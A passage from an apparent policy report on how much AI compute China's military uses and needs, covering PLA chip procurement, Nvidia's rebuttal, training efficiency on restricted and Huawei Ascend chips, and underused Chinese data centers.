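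More important, secret purchases don't appear in open tenders. Probasco and colleagues had no classified documents, and they think the PLA advertises openly partly to reach commercial companies outside the traditional defense industry. It would have much less reason to advertise a sensitive project for an established defense contractor. Also, the requests that the CSET researchers studied are no longer online, and the university's two H200 notices disappeared from its website within weeks. So the lack of notices for a 50,000-chip military cluster is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

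Some of the gaps could make the military look more dependent on American chips than it is. WireScreen searched for records of high-end chips, and its main findings are about American ones. Researchers who read the notices without that focus also found many requests that require domestic technology. Jamestown Foundation describes a private company, Shanxi 100 Trust, that sells computing systems based mainly on Huawei's processors and Ascend chips. The company has won defense contracts for AI hardware worth tens of millions of yuan, more than most of the reported Nvidia contracts.

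### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia denies that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) depends on its chips. A spokesman, John Rizzo, told The New York Times that advanced AI typically runs on 100,000 chips or more, and that the military's requests fall far short of that. The company told The Wire China that it was "silly" to suggest that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", since China has enough domestic chips for all its military needs "with millions to spare". It added that the PLA relying on American technology would make no more sense than the US military relying on Chinese technology. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but parts of it are right.

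The military has tried to buy more than a few dozen chips. If each of WireScreen's 58 H100 records was for just one eight-chip server, that would be 464 chips, and the H100 accounts for only about a tenth of the records that name an accelerator. The universities in the C4ADS study bought 56 chips in six and a half months. C4ADS (2026) later noted that this count almost certainly understates the true volume, because it covers a short period and includes only chips named explicitly in documents. Some of the chips also don't look second-hand. The H200s that Northwestern Polytechnical bought are among the best chips Nvidia makes, though the records contain little about where its suppliers got their processors.

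Nvidia is probably right about the number of domestic chips. By ChinaTalk's count, Huawei alone had supplied about 1.25 million Ascend chips by the end of 2025, and the documented military requests are for far fewer. PLA researchers have written that DeepSeek's efficient models can do advanced reasoning on Ascend chips, so the military could do much of its AI work without Nvidia's chips. But the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips still trail those of Nvidia and AMD. Its annual report also concluded that the PLA is seeking Nvidia's chips for AI-enabled weapons, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

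Even if domestic chips are plentiful, military units probably keep requesting Nvidia's partly because of software. Programmers have written much of the world's AI and simulation code for Nvidia's chips, and hashcat users mostly run it on graphics processors like Nvidia's, so a small unit with a three-month deadline may not want to adapt its programs. Some units may also want to take the chips apart to study them, a possibility The New York Times raises. The PLA seems to prefer Nvidia's chips for some jobs but not to rely on them, since it could manage without them with some difficulty.

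Nvidia's reply also leaves out the PLA's indirect access to its chips. According to McFaul and Bresnick, China's most capable models come from commercial laboratories rather than the government, and the PLA then deploys them. DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips. The Wire China cites an Epoch AI finding that more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The PLA can therefore benefit from many Nvidia chips without owning any. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that slowing the laboratories would slow the military too. That is plausible for future models, but the PLA would still have the ones it has already downloaded.

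### How much compute each military use needs

Rizzo's figure of 100,000 chips applies to training a frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its time), but militaries have many other uses for AI.

Software on a drone or missile needs the least compute, because the processor has to be small and light and run on the vehicle's own power. CryptoRank describes a canceled request in which the Chinese military sought a 33-pound robotic dog with an Nvidia Jetson, a small computing module that US rules generally don't restrict. Experts at a PLA artillery academy have written that DeepSeek's R1 is too large for small autonomous platforms, according to Jamestown Foundation. Developers would instead train a smaller recognition or navigation program on the ground and copy it to every vehicle. Each vehicle would need its own cheap module, but one training run could serve them all.

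Running an existing model for planning, intelligence or cyber work takes one server or a few. For example, the sixteen H100s that the PLA laboratory requested could run eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model at once. Each copy takes up about 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two chips can hold it. The eight-chip servers that Northwestern Polytechnical rented for fine-tuning suggest that adapting a model to military data takes a similar amount of compute. Bloomberg journalists found more than 25 Chinese universities and laboratories with military or defense-industry ties that use or want older Nvidia chips. In many cases the records pointed to rented compute or a single eight-chip server, according to Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*.

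Password cracking is another use for these chips, although it isn't AI. Each chip can try its own list of passwords without waiting for the others, so a unit can make nearly full use of old or scattered chips. The four A100 servers in the hashcat request would hold at most 32 chips if they were the usual kind.

The compute used for weapons physics simulations varies more widely. At the small end, another institute at Northwestern Polytechnical bought time on at least 24 A100s in April 2026 to simulate structures and fluid flow. In 2024, a PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide A100s or the older V100s. Those core-hours equal about 1,140 processor cores running for a year, or roughly a dozen ordinary servers.

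The largest contract in WireScreen's records, worth about $55 million, is to supply a 474-server cluster to the National University of Defense Technology, a military university that has been on the Entity List since 2015. At the H100's 2022 price, $55 million would buy about 1,600 chips with nothing left for other equipment, so the cluster's capacity is unlikely to be much above 1,600 H100-equivalents.

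Some states use far more compute for simulation. El Capitan, a supercomputer that the United States built mainly to model its nuclear weapons, has more than 40,000 accelerators. But a state can design a warhead with much less. The United States designed the warhead types in its current stockpile before it stopped nuclear testing in 1992, on computers much slower than a single H100. It also had live tests to check the calculations against, and a country that no longer tests has to make up for that with more detailed simulations. There is therefore no clear limit to how much compute simulation can use, but even a few thousand chips are very useful.

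Training a frontier model takes much more compute. Rizzo's figure of 100,000 chips is consistent with public information about GPT-6 Astra. That model's Blackwell cluster has the peak speed of about 250,000 H100s, or about an eighth of all AI compute in China at the end of 2025.

The university's cluster falls far short of this. With 1,600 H100s and the same share of chips in service, utilization and 90-day run as the first section's example, it would produce about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-4 and less than 1 percent of what a cluster like GPT-6 Astra's could deliver. DeepSeek used a similar amount of compute to train its V3 model in 2024, on 2,048 H800s, but the military can already download V3 for free.

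Inference can also need a very large amount of compute, because demand grows with the number of users. Suppose an H100 running a 70-billion-parameter model produces 1,000 fragments of text a second, and each user needs 20 a second to read comfortably. These are rough but fairly cautious assumptions. One chip then serves 50 people, and the laboratory's sixteen chips would serve 800. If 200,000 of the PLA's roughly 2 million members used the system at once, they would need 4,000 chips, and a much larger model might need ten times as many. AI agents, which work through long tasks without a person reading along, could raise the number further, and a cyber command might want to run as many as it could.

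| Military use | Example | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Software on a drone, missile or robot | One Jetson module in a robotic dog (CryptoRank) | One small module per vehicle |
| Running or adapting an existing model | 16 H100s (McFaul and Bresnick); eight-H200 servers (AsiaOne) | About 8 to 32 |
| Physics simulation for weapons | 24 A100s (AsiaOne); 474-node cluster (WireScreen) | Tens to a few thousand |
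| Serving a model to a whole military | 200,000 simultaneous users (rough calculation) | Thousands to tens of thousands |
| Training a frontier model | "100,000 chips or more" (Nvidia, in The New York Times) | 100,000 or more |

### Where full value matters

For the smaller jobs, it matters little whether a state gets full value out of its chips. If the PLA laboratory ran its H100s only a third as well as a good commercial operator would, it could make up the difference by using 48 chips instead of 16, at an extra cost of about $1.1 million at the 2022 price. Even the 1,600 H100-equivalents in the defense university's cluster would be less than a tenth of a percent of the total inside China. A military could waste most of its chips and still do all the modeling, translation and password cracking that appears in the notices.

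Limits on a country's total compute are therefore unlikely to keep AI out of its armed forces. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models reduce the compute Chinese companies need to put AI to work, so even successful controls on training compute may not stop China from gaining an advantage in industry. The same reasoning applies to a military that downloads its models. A ban on military buyers would also be hard to enforce, because a purchase of sixteen chips is easy to miss and renting a server doesn't transfer any chips to the military.

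Wasted compute matters much more for a frontier model. A project that used its chips a third as efficiently as OpenAI would need 750,000 H100-equivalents to match the GPT-6 Astra cluster. That is more than a third of all the AI compute inside China at the end of 2025, and the project would have to take most of those chips from the companies that now train the country's best models.

It is also unclear how much the PLA would gain from a secret training project. If it uses commercial models, it gets most of the benefit of frontier training without paying for any of it. But foreign militaries can download the same models and look for weaknesses. Some PLA analysts worry about this, data leaks and enemies manipulating the software, according to the Jamestown Foundation. A secret training project would make most sense for a state that wanted a model better than any public one, or that didn't want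 its rivals to know what it had. Such a state would need to run a very large cluster well.

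## How much useful work can be got out of restricted chips?

A state under export controls would have to build any large training cluster from slowed-down Nvidia chips, smuggled chips or domestic ones. Chinese companies have already trained large models on such chips and published how they did it. The best-known account, DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, is the strongest evidence that chip restrictions matter less than they seem to.

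### Why a cluster never reaches its peak speed

A chip reaches its peak speed only when it always has numbers ready to multiply. It spends much of its time waiting, often for its own memory. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but its memory can deliver only about 1.7 × 10^12 of them a second. To run at full speed, the chip has to use each number it fetches nearly 600 times. Training allows a lot of reuse because it multiplies large matrices (tables of numbers) together. Generating text allows much less because each step multiplies a large matrix by only a short list of numbers.

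Chips also lose time waiting for data from each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, puts the overhead of exchanging data at 10 to 15 percent on just 64 chips. On a 512-chip cluster, network congestion can make a job run two to three times slower when its servers are scattered at random than when they are next to each other.

Faults also reduce the useful work a cluster can do. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours, according to its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. After each interruption, the run has to restart from a saved copy and work back up to full speed. A good team can automate most of this recovery. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company that also develops AI, trained an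 earlier model for 30 days with the system available 98.48 percent of the time and no manual repairs, according to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025).

These losses are easy to miss. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that when memory is the bottleneck, the standard measure of how busy a chip is can stay high while its useful arithmetic drops. A manager could see every chip marked as busy while getting a fifth of their peak speed.

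### Measured utilization

Engineers measure utilization by working out how much arithmetic a training run strictly requires and dividing it by what the chips could have done at peak speed:

**utilization = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip)**

Training a model on a token, which is a fragment of text, takes roughly six FLOP for each parameter that the model uses to process it. Making a prediction takes two of these, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. This count excludes extra work, such as recalculating results that the chip had no room to store.

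The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives the newest published figures, which are 21 percent on Nvidia's B300 chips during steady running and 18 percent after counting the cluster's warm-up time after restarts. In May, *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) gave 26 percent for one large run, although the chips' own counters showed 34 percent. In January, *Mecellem Models* (2026) reported median figures of 19 to 21 percent for training small Turkish-language models on H100s in a Spanish public supercomputer.

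Older figures are higher. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s, and engineers at ByteDance reported 55 percent in a 2024 test on more than 12,000 chips. The decline is probably due to changes in chips and models rather than worse engineering. A B300 has more than twice the 16-bit peak speed of an H100, so the same delay wastes more computation, and many newer models require more communication between chips. The leading American laboratories no longer publish such figures, so outsiders don't know whether they do better.

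Differences of a few percentage points mean little because engineers count calculations differently. The Beam team left out one type of calculation that made up about 2 percent of the total. Others include it, and some count it twice as heavily as others. Still, the 35 percent in the first section's example looks like a good result for a strong team and a generous assumption for an ordinary one. The handbook's advice to aim for more than 40 percent is even further from what the teams that published in 2026 achieved.

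### How DeepSeek trained V3 on slowed-down chips

DeepSeek trained V3 in late 2024 on 2,048 H800s. To meet the US rules of the time, Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between these chips from the H100's 900 gigabytes a second to 400. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the main stage of training covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on the whole cluster. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), Zhao, Deng and colleagues, all of DeepSeek, describe how the limits of the hardware shaped the model.

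The most important change was a "mixture of experts". An ordinary (dense) model uses all its parameters for every token. V3's engineers split much of each layer into many small sub-networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training it takes about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. This eased the most basic limit, the small amount of arithmetic that 2,048 chips can do.

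The mixture-of-experts design also made the slow links a bigger problem. A token's experts may sit on another chip, so the cluster has to send the token there and bring the result back, layer after layer. DeepSeek's engineers kept the chips busy during most of this delay by processing two batches of data at once. While one batch travels between chips, the chips calculate on the other, then the two swap. This works as long as sending one batch takes no longer than calculating on the other. The engineers also cut memory use enough to avoid splitting single matrices across several chips, a common technique that depends heavily on the links Nvidia had slowed.

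DeepSeek's engineers also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Shorter numbers take half the memory and half the time to move, and an H800 can multiply them about twice as fast. Rounding errors can build up and ruin the model, so the engineers kept 16-bit numbers for the data passing in and out of each component. DeepSeek says it was the first to show that this works on an extremely large model.

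The last big change mostly helps with running the finished model. While generating text, a model stores information about every earlier token to avoid recalculating it. V3 compresses this store to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1's largest version. A 100,000-token document therefore takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 52, on a chip that has 80. The compression eases limits on both memory size and memory speed.

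### What DeepSeek gained

DeepSeek didn't publish V3's utilization, but its other figures are enough to estimate it. At six FLOP per parameter, V3's 37 billion active parameters require 222 billion FLOP per token, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for all 14.8 trillion training tokens. Dividing by 2.664 million chip-hours gives about 343 trillion FLOP per second (TFLOP/s) for each chip. That is 35 percent of the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, or 39 percent with the fuller count of 250 billion FLOP per token. Both rates are under 20 percent of the chip's higher 8-bit peak.

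DeepSeek's engineers got about as much out of each slowed-down chip as Meta got out of a normal H100, so they seem to have avoided nearly all the performance loss from the slow links. The main saving came from V3's design, which needed about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as Llama's. A dense model of Llama's size, trained on the same tokens at the same utilization, would have taken DeepSeek's cluster almost a year and a half.

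Commentators often quote V3's cost as $5.6 million, but that figure assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and covers only the final training, not the earlier experiments. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's published size and predicts 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. It concludes that DeepSeek's design does not "somehow evade previous scaling laws".

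The V3 case should not be generalized too far, for two reasons. First, its cluster of 2,048 chips is about a fiftieth the size of those that train the leading models of 2026, and faults and network congestion both get worse with size. Second, the H800 was only mildly restricted, since Nvidia left its arithmetic speed unchanged. Scheduling communication to overlap with calculation can make up for slow links between chips, but it can't make up for slow arithmetic.

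Slow links also limited V3's speed after it was trained. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a user could get at most 67 tokens a second from V3 on chips joined by a common type of network connection, because of the time tokens spend traveling to experts and back in each of V3's 61 layers. On a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which have much faster links, the theoretical limit is about 1,200. Sixty-seven tokens a second is plenty for a person reading along, but slow for AI agents that generate long chains of reasoning before they act.

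Some restrictions have much less effect. The Washington think tank IFP calculated in 2025 that the H20, which has slow arithmetic but fast memory, was 20 percent faster than the banned H100 at inference. A state that mainly wanted to run existing models would have lost no speed by having to buy H20s.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

DeepSeek's engineers had to work around one slow part of an otherwise excellent chip that had mature software. Huawei's Ascend chips are weaker in several ways, and the software is probably the biggest difference. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". Programmers also have to keep rewriting tools that already work on Nvidia's chips. For example, the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, replaces large parts of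 the original code and supports only some of its features, according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026).

The best-known setback came in 2025, when DeepSeek reportedly tried and failed to train its R2 model on Ascend chips (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The reported causes were unstable hardware, slow links between chips and poor software, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training. DeepSeek probably had the best record of any Chinese company at getting value from limited hardware, so its failure is strong evidence that skill alone didn't solve these problems at that point.

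Huawei's own engineers did better in the same period. They reported about 30 percent utilization when training the Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). That is close to what DeepSeek got from its H800s, but Huawei makes the chips, writes their software and could tune both for the run, which few customers can do.

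In June 2026 Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model that has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them per token. Meituan trained it on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. The company didn't name the chipmaker, but Shen (2026) reports in *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* that it said it had used Huawei's communication software. Meituan also said that its chips had less memory than an H800, and that this was the main bottleneck. Cunningham infers that they were Ascend 910Bs or something similar, because Huawei's newer chips have more memory.

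Meituan hasn't published LongCat-2.0's utilization, but it said the cluster processed more than a trillion tokens a day, according to a Chinese-language news report, *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026). A trillion tokens a day at 288 billion FLOP each, spread over 50,000 chips, is about 67 TFLOP/s per chip. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) gives a peak of about 353 TFLOP/s for each processor in a recent Ascend cluster. If Meituan's chips were similar, their utilization was about 19 percent.

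A second calculation points to the same figure or lower. Training on more than 35 trillion tokens took "millions of accelerator-days", according to Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* model card. Two million accelerator-days would mean about 16 percent utilization over the whole run, and three million about 11 percent. To get that far, Meituan's engineers had cut the daily failure rate by more than 70 percent and raised utilization by a factor of 1.5, so they may have started at around 13 percent.

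The following table compares the runs, using the peak speed for 16-bit numbers. The figures for V3 and LongCat-2.0 are the calculations above.

| Training run | Chip | Peak (TFLOP/s) | Utilization | Useful speed per chip (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026 | B300 | 2,250 | 18–21% | 405–470 |
| LongCat-2.0, 2026 | Ascend 910B or similar | about 353 | about 19% | about 67 |
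| *Mecellem Models*, 2026 | H100 | 989 | 19–21% | 185–205 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | H800 | 989 | about 35% | about 340 |
| Llama 3, 2024 | H100 | 989 | 38–43% | 375–425 |

The skill of the team matters greatly. DeepSeek got more useful work out of each H800 than the Turkish-language team got out of each unrestricted H100, and not much less than the Beam team got out of a chip with more than twice the peak speed. The chip matters too, since each H800 in DeepSeek's cluster did about as much useful work as five chips in Meituan's, although its peak speed is less than three times as high.

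ChinaTalk's count of 904,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese-made chips is based on peak speed. If Meituan's result is typical, those chips would do only about half as much training as the same number of H100-equivalents run the way DeepSeek ran its H800s. A cluster of 100,000 chips like Meituan's, run as efficiently as Meituan's for 90 days, would perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than twice the compute used to train GPT-4, but about a fifth of what 100,000 H100s produced in the first section's example.

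A state also can't just add up its chips, because Cambricon, Huawei and the other Chinese chipmakers use different software, number formats and communication systems. Cunningham found little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several brands. Chips from the smaller brands can still run finished models and experiments, which frees Huawei's Ascend chips for the main training run.

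### Progress on domestic chips by late 2026

LongCat-2.0 showed that Chinese companies can train a large model on domestic chips. Cunningham estimates that its training took about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly three times as much as V3's. But a cluster like GPT-6 Astra's could deliver about 60 times LongCat-2.0's total in 90 days, and Cunningham reports that the model ranks well below the leading ones in independent tests.

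DeepSeek has moved to Huawei's chips gradually. It released V4 in April 2026 and announced that the model could run on them, but it had trained V4 on Nvidia chips, according to two industry sources in The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*. By June a Huawei-led team had used about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train the largest version of V4, James reports. Post-training refines a model that has already learned from most of its data. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a smaller post-training run on 128 chips that completed all 800 steps without skipping any. Neither account gives an efficiency figure.

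DeepSeek plans to take the harder step of training its V5 model on Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, expects this to happen in 2027. The 950 can do the 8-bit arithmetic that helped V3 and that the 910C doesn't support directly. In December DeepSeek also published the software it uses to run its models on Ascend chips (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*), so other Chinese teams, including military ones, can now use it for free.

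The gap has closed further for running models than for training them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July that four Huawei chips equal one recent Nvidia chip. Cunningham checked this claim by comparing Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's GB300. He found the ratio fair for running models, where the GB300 is about three times as fast. For training, he estimates that a GB300 does eight to ten times as much work as a 950DT.

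He also estimates that Kimi K3, one of China's best models, needed 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. He calculates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could train a model of that scale in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 depending on utilization and faults. The same number of GB300s would take about five days. With experiments and post-training included, he thinks a developer would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year. A determined state could afford that many, but it would also need a team as good as Meituan's, which has been working on LongCat since 2023.

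### Better utilization and better algorithms

V3's engineers raised utilization, and they also improved the algorithm to get a better model out of the same arithmetic. These two gains have very different consequences for a state with few chips.

A team that starts at 35 percent utilization could nearly triple its output by running its chips at peak speed, but no large training run has come close to that. Reaching the 55 percent that ByteDance reported would raise output by about 60 percent. There is more room for improvement on Ascend chips, where going from Meituan's 19 percent to DeepSeek's 35 percent would raise output by about 80 percent.

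Using shorter numbers can raise this ceiling somewhat. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) describes training with 4-bit numbers on recent Nvidia chips, and notes that utilization measured against the 16-bit peak can then exceed 100 percent. This is possible because the chips have a higher peak speed for shorter numbers. But engineers can halve the length of a number only a few times, and the method works only on chips built for it.

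Better algorithms have no fixed limit like the 100 percent cap on utilization. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, the compute needed falls nearly threefold each year, so raising utilization from 35 to 100 percent would save about as much compute as one year of algorithmic progress.

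That estimate is the best known, but it is getting old. It measured how well models predict text, so it missed most gains from post-training, which have become large. DeepSeek's July 2026 update of its smaller V4 model kept the same design and size, but DeepSeek says it now beats the preview of the bigger version on several tests thanks to more post-training. The current rate could well be higher than threefold a year. V3's tenfold saving over Llama 3.1 isn't a clean measure of the rate either, because Meta deliberately chose a simpler design that was easier to train.

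Algorithms also spread much more easily than chips. V3's mixture of experts built on published work by Google researchers, and DeepSeek's engineers adapted its method of predicting several tokens at once from a paper by Gloeckle and colleagues. Meituan based LongCat-2.0's attention system on one that DeepSeek had published. A rival with more chips can read the same papers. Suppose a state has 100,000 H100s and its rival has a million. If both adopt an algorithm that triples the value of every FLOP, the rival is still ten times ahead. But if only the state raises its utilization, from 35 to 55 percent, the rival's lead shrinks to a little over six times.

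In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas predicts that China will look for algorithms that need much less compute, to make US chip controls less relevant. He seems right about the incentive but too optimistic about how far this would help China catch up with the United States. A state could try to keep its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's, but finding new algorithms takes many experiments, which require chips. American laboratories have more chips, and they now publish much less than they used to.

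Shared algorithms don't help a state catch up with its rivals, because the rivals improve too. They do help it build a model with a fixed level of ability, such as one that can find flaws in a certain kind of software. If better algorithms cut the number of chips needed to a third each year, a job that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 33,000 in a year and 11,000 the year after. A chip shortage would then delay such a project by a year or two rather than prevent it.

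## Do governments use expensive computers well in practice?

DeepSeek and Meituan are companies whose engineers trained models that their own businesses needed. A government that buys chips may have no such engineers and no urgent use for the hardware. China's publicly backed data centers are the obvious place to test the common assumption that no state would waste machines that cost it billions.

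### China's idle data centers

The building boom began in 2022, when Beijing launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a plan to serve customers in the east from data centers in western regions with cheap energy. A Reuters review of procurement documents, carried by Malay Mail (2025), found state spending on computing centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion (about $3.4 billion) in 2024. By March 2025 China had 106 AI data centers in operation and another 101 announced, with at least one in every region except Tibet, according to Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025).

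Many Chinese AI data centers were little used. Four sources told Reuters that utilization was around 20 to 30 percent. Local governments and investors had dropped more than 100 projects in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) repeats a figure from MIT Technology Review that up to 80 percent of newly built capacity was unused. That figure came from Chinese news outlets and covers only new centers, some of which had had little time to find customers.

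The main cause seems to have been that the people who ordered the centers didn't need the computing. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) explains that local officials have targets for investment, racks and total peak speed, while AI companies care about the price of a chip-hour. One rural county planned a 1.5 billion yuan center. Construction grants and vouchers for computing time also attracted investors who knew little about the industry, many of whom expected government bodies and state-owned companies to be their customers.

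The sites were often poor too. Planners justified the move west by saying that electricity can make up 70 percent of a data center's operating costs. But chips and construction dominate the full cost of an AI data center, and electricity is only about 5 percent of it over three years, according to Irene and Nick in *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*. Distance matters little for training but more for running models, which is where demand has moved. Signals from some regions take 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, while the most demanding uses require 5 milliseconds, according to Guo (2026) in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*.

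Some centers also bought the wrong chips. In late November 2026 Study Times, a newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School, complained that centers backed by local governments had bought mid- and low-end chips that couldn't keep up with large models, according to The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026). Guo reports that centers with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips run at close to full load, while most centers with smaller brands sit idle. Customers would have to adapt their software to the smaller brands, and few want to take that risk.

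Many operators also lacked the skills for complex AI work, as Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* described early in the boom. Chinese commentators still raise this problem. According to Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), a badly connected cluster of 1,000 chips may do less work than a well-tuned one of 200.

### What the 2026 figures measure

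China's industry ministry reported that 71.4 percent of the country's data center racks were occupied at the end of June 2026. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) calls this figure a "utilization rate", but the Chinese version, *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (Zhou and Tang, 2026), uses a term that means rack occupancy. A rack counts as occupied once it has equipment in it, even if the equipment is idle. The figure also covers every kind of data center, including those without AI chips.

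Other measures of utilization are much lower. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, found that AI centers supplied 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 percent. Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) reports that Zhang Jin, a Tencent Cloud manager, puts average utilization below 30 percent. He multiplies the speed at which chips run, about 60 percent of what it should be, by the share of capacity that centers have enough work to fill, about 50 percent.

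| Measure | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Rack occupancy | Racks with equipment in them | 71.4%, all data centers, June 2026 (Zhou and Tang) |
| Chip-hours used | Hours of chip time used, out of hours available | 36.8%, AI centers, 2025 (Huxiu) |
| Load × efficiency | How full the chips are, times how fast they run | Under 30%, AI centers, 2026 (Huxiu) |
| Share of peak speed | Useful arithmetic while training | About 19%, LongCat-2.0 (calculated in the last section) |

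These losses multiply. Suppose a center's chips are in use 37 percent of the time and reach 20 percent of peak speed while they work. The center then delivers about 7 percent of its peak, less than a quarter of the 31.5 percent in the first section's example.

If a chip-hour means one hour on one chip, Guo can't be right to treat 36.8 percent as the figure for the whole country. A supply of 3.8 billion chip-hours equals only about 430,000 chips running all year, but by ChinaTalk's count, Chinese buyers had obtained 2.75 million H20s and Ascend chips alone by the end of 2025. CAICT's figure probably leaves out most of the chips that large technology companies run for themselves.

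Those companies are short of chips. Alibaba's chief executive says almost none of the chips in its cloud are idle, and Huxiu reports utilization of 90 to 95 percent at the leading rental platforms. In early 2026 the price of a one-year H100 contract rose by nearly 40 percent in six months, according to UDN's *量價齊升 陸算力租賃Q1業績狂飆*. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) call the belief that China's data centers are empty a "lazy" assumption, and they are right about the country as a whole.

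The waste is mostly in centers that local governments and small operators own. Among centers with around 1,000 chips, the leading ones reach 60 to 85 percent utilization, while most state-owned and western ones reach 25 to 45 percent, according to Guo. Location and chip brand also contribute to this gap. But state ownership doesn't always lead to waste, since the three state telecom companies make an overall profit on their computing business.

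### Beijing's plan to pool the surplus

The central government noticed the problem by early 2025. Its planning agency reviewed the industry, banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects and prepared to require a minimum level of use from new projects. The industry ministry began linking the existing centers so that a single national cloud service could sell their spare capacity. *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* (Gong, 2025) describes the ministry's plan to settle the technical standards by 2026. CAICT expects standardized connections nationwide by 2028.

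Progress has been slow. By the end of 2025 the national platform monitored 1,129 facilities but could send work to only 110,000 petaFLOP/s of their capacity, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*. That was 7 percent of the country's 1.59 million petaFLOP/s of AI compute. By July 2026 about 70 percent of AI capacity had some connection to the network, according to Huxiu, but a connected center can't necessarily accept outside jobs. Guo reports that efficiency drops sharply when a job runs across different brands of chip.

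Even a perfect pool wouldn't produce a large training cluster, since a thousand chips in each of a hundred cities can't exchange results as fast as 100,000 in one place. A pool is better suited to small, independent jobs, which make up most of the documented military requests. The idle centers therefore give the PLA a reserve for running downloaded models, although there is no public evidence that it uses them this way. Strider and SCSP call the PLA "a central beneficiary" of the data center boom and found that 88 of 856 organizations involved had ties to the military, the defense industry or organizations under US sanctions, but these ties don't establish whose jobs run on the chips.

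Local governments still plan some computing projects poorly. Huxiu describes a site in western China built for 100,000 domestic chips with less than 20 percent of its racks occupied, and in October 2026 President Xi Jinping was still warning against blind competition and development that ignored local conditions. The planning agency cites estimates of 4 trillion yuan (about $560 billion) in computing investment from 2026 to 2030, so wasting even a small share would be expensive.

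### Chinese supercomputers

The national supercomputers had a stronger sponsor than the county data centers. Tianhe-2, which China's National University of Defense Technology built, was the world's fastest computer from 2013 to 2016. It used 48,000 Intel accelerators, according to Pilz and colleagues. In February 2015 the US government put the university and three national supercomputing centers on its trade blacklist, saying it believed Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine were used in "nuclear explosive activities". It then refused Intel a license to supply chips for an upgrade.

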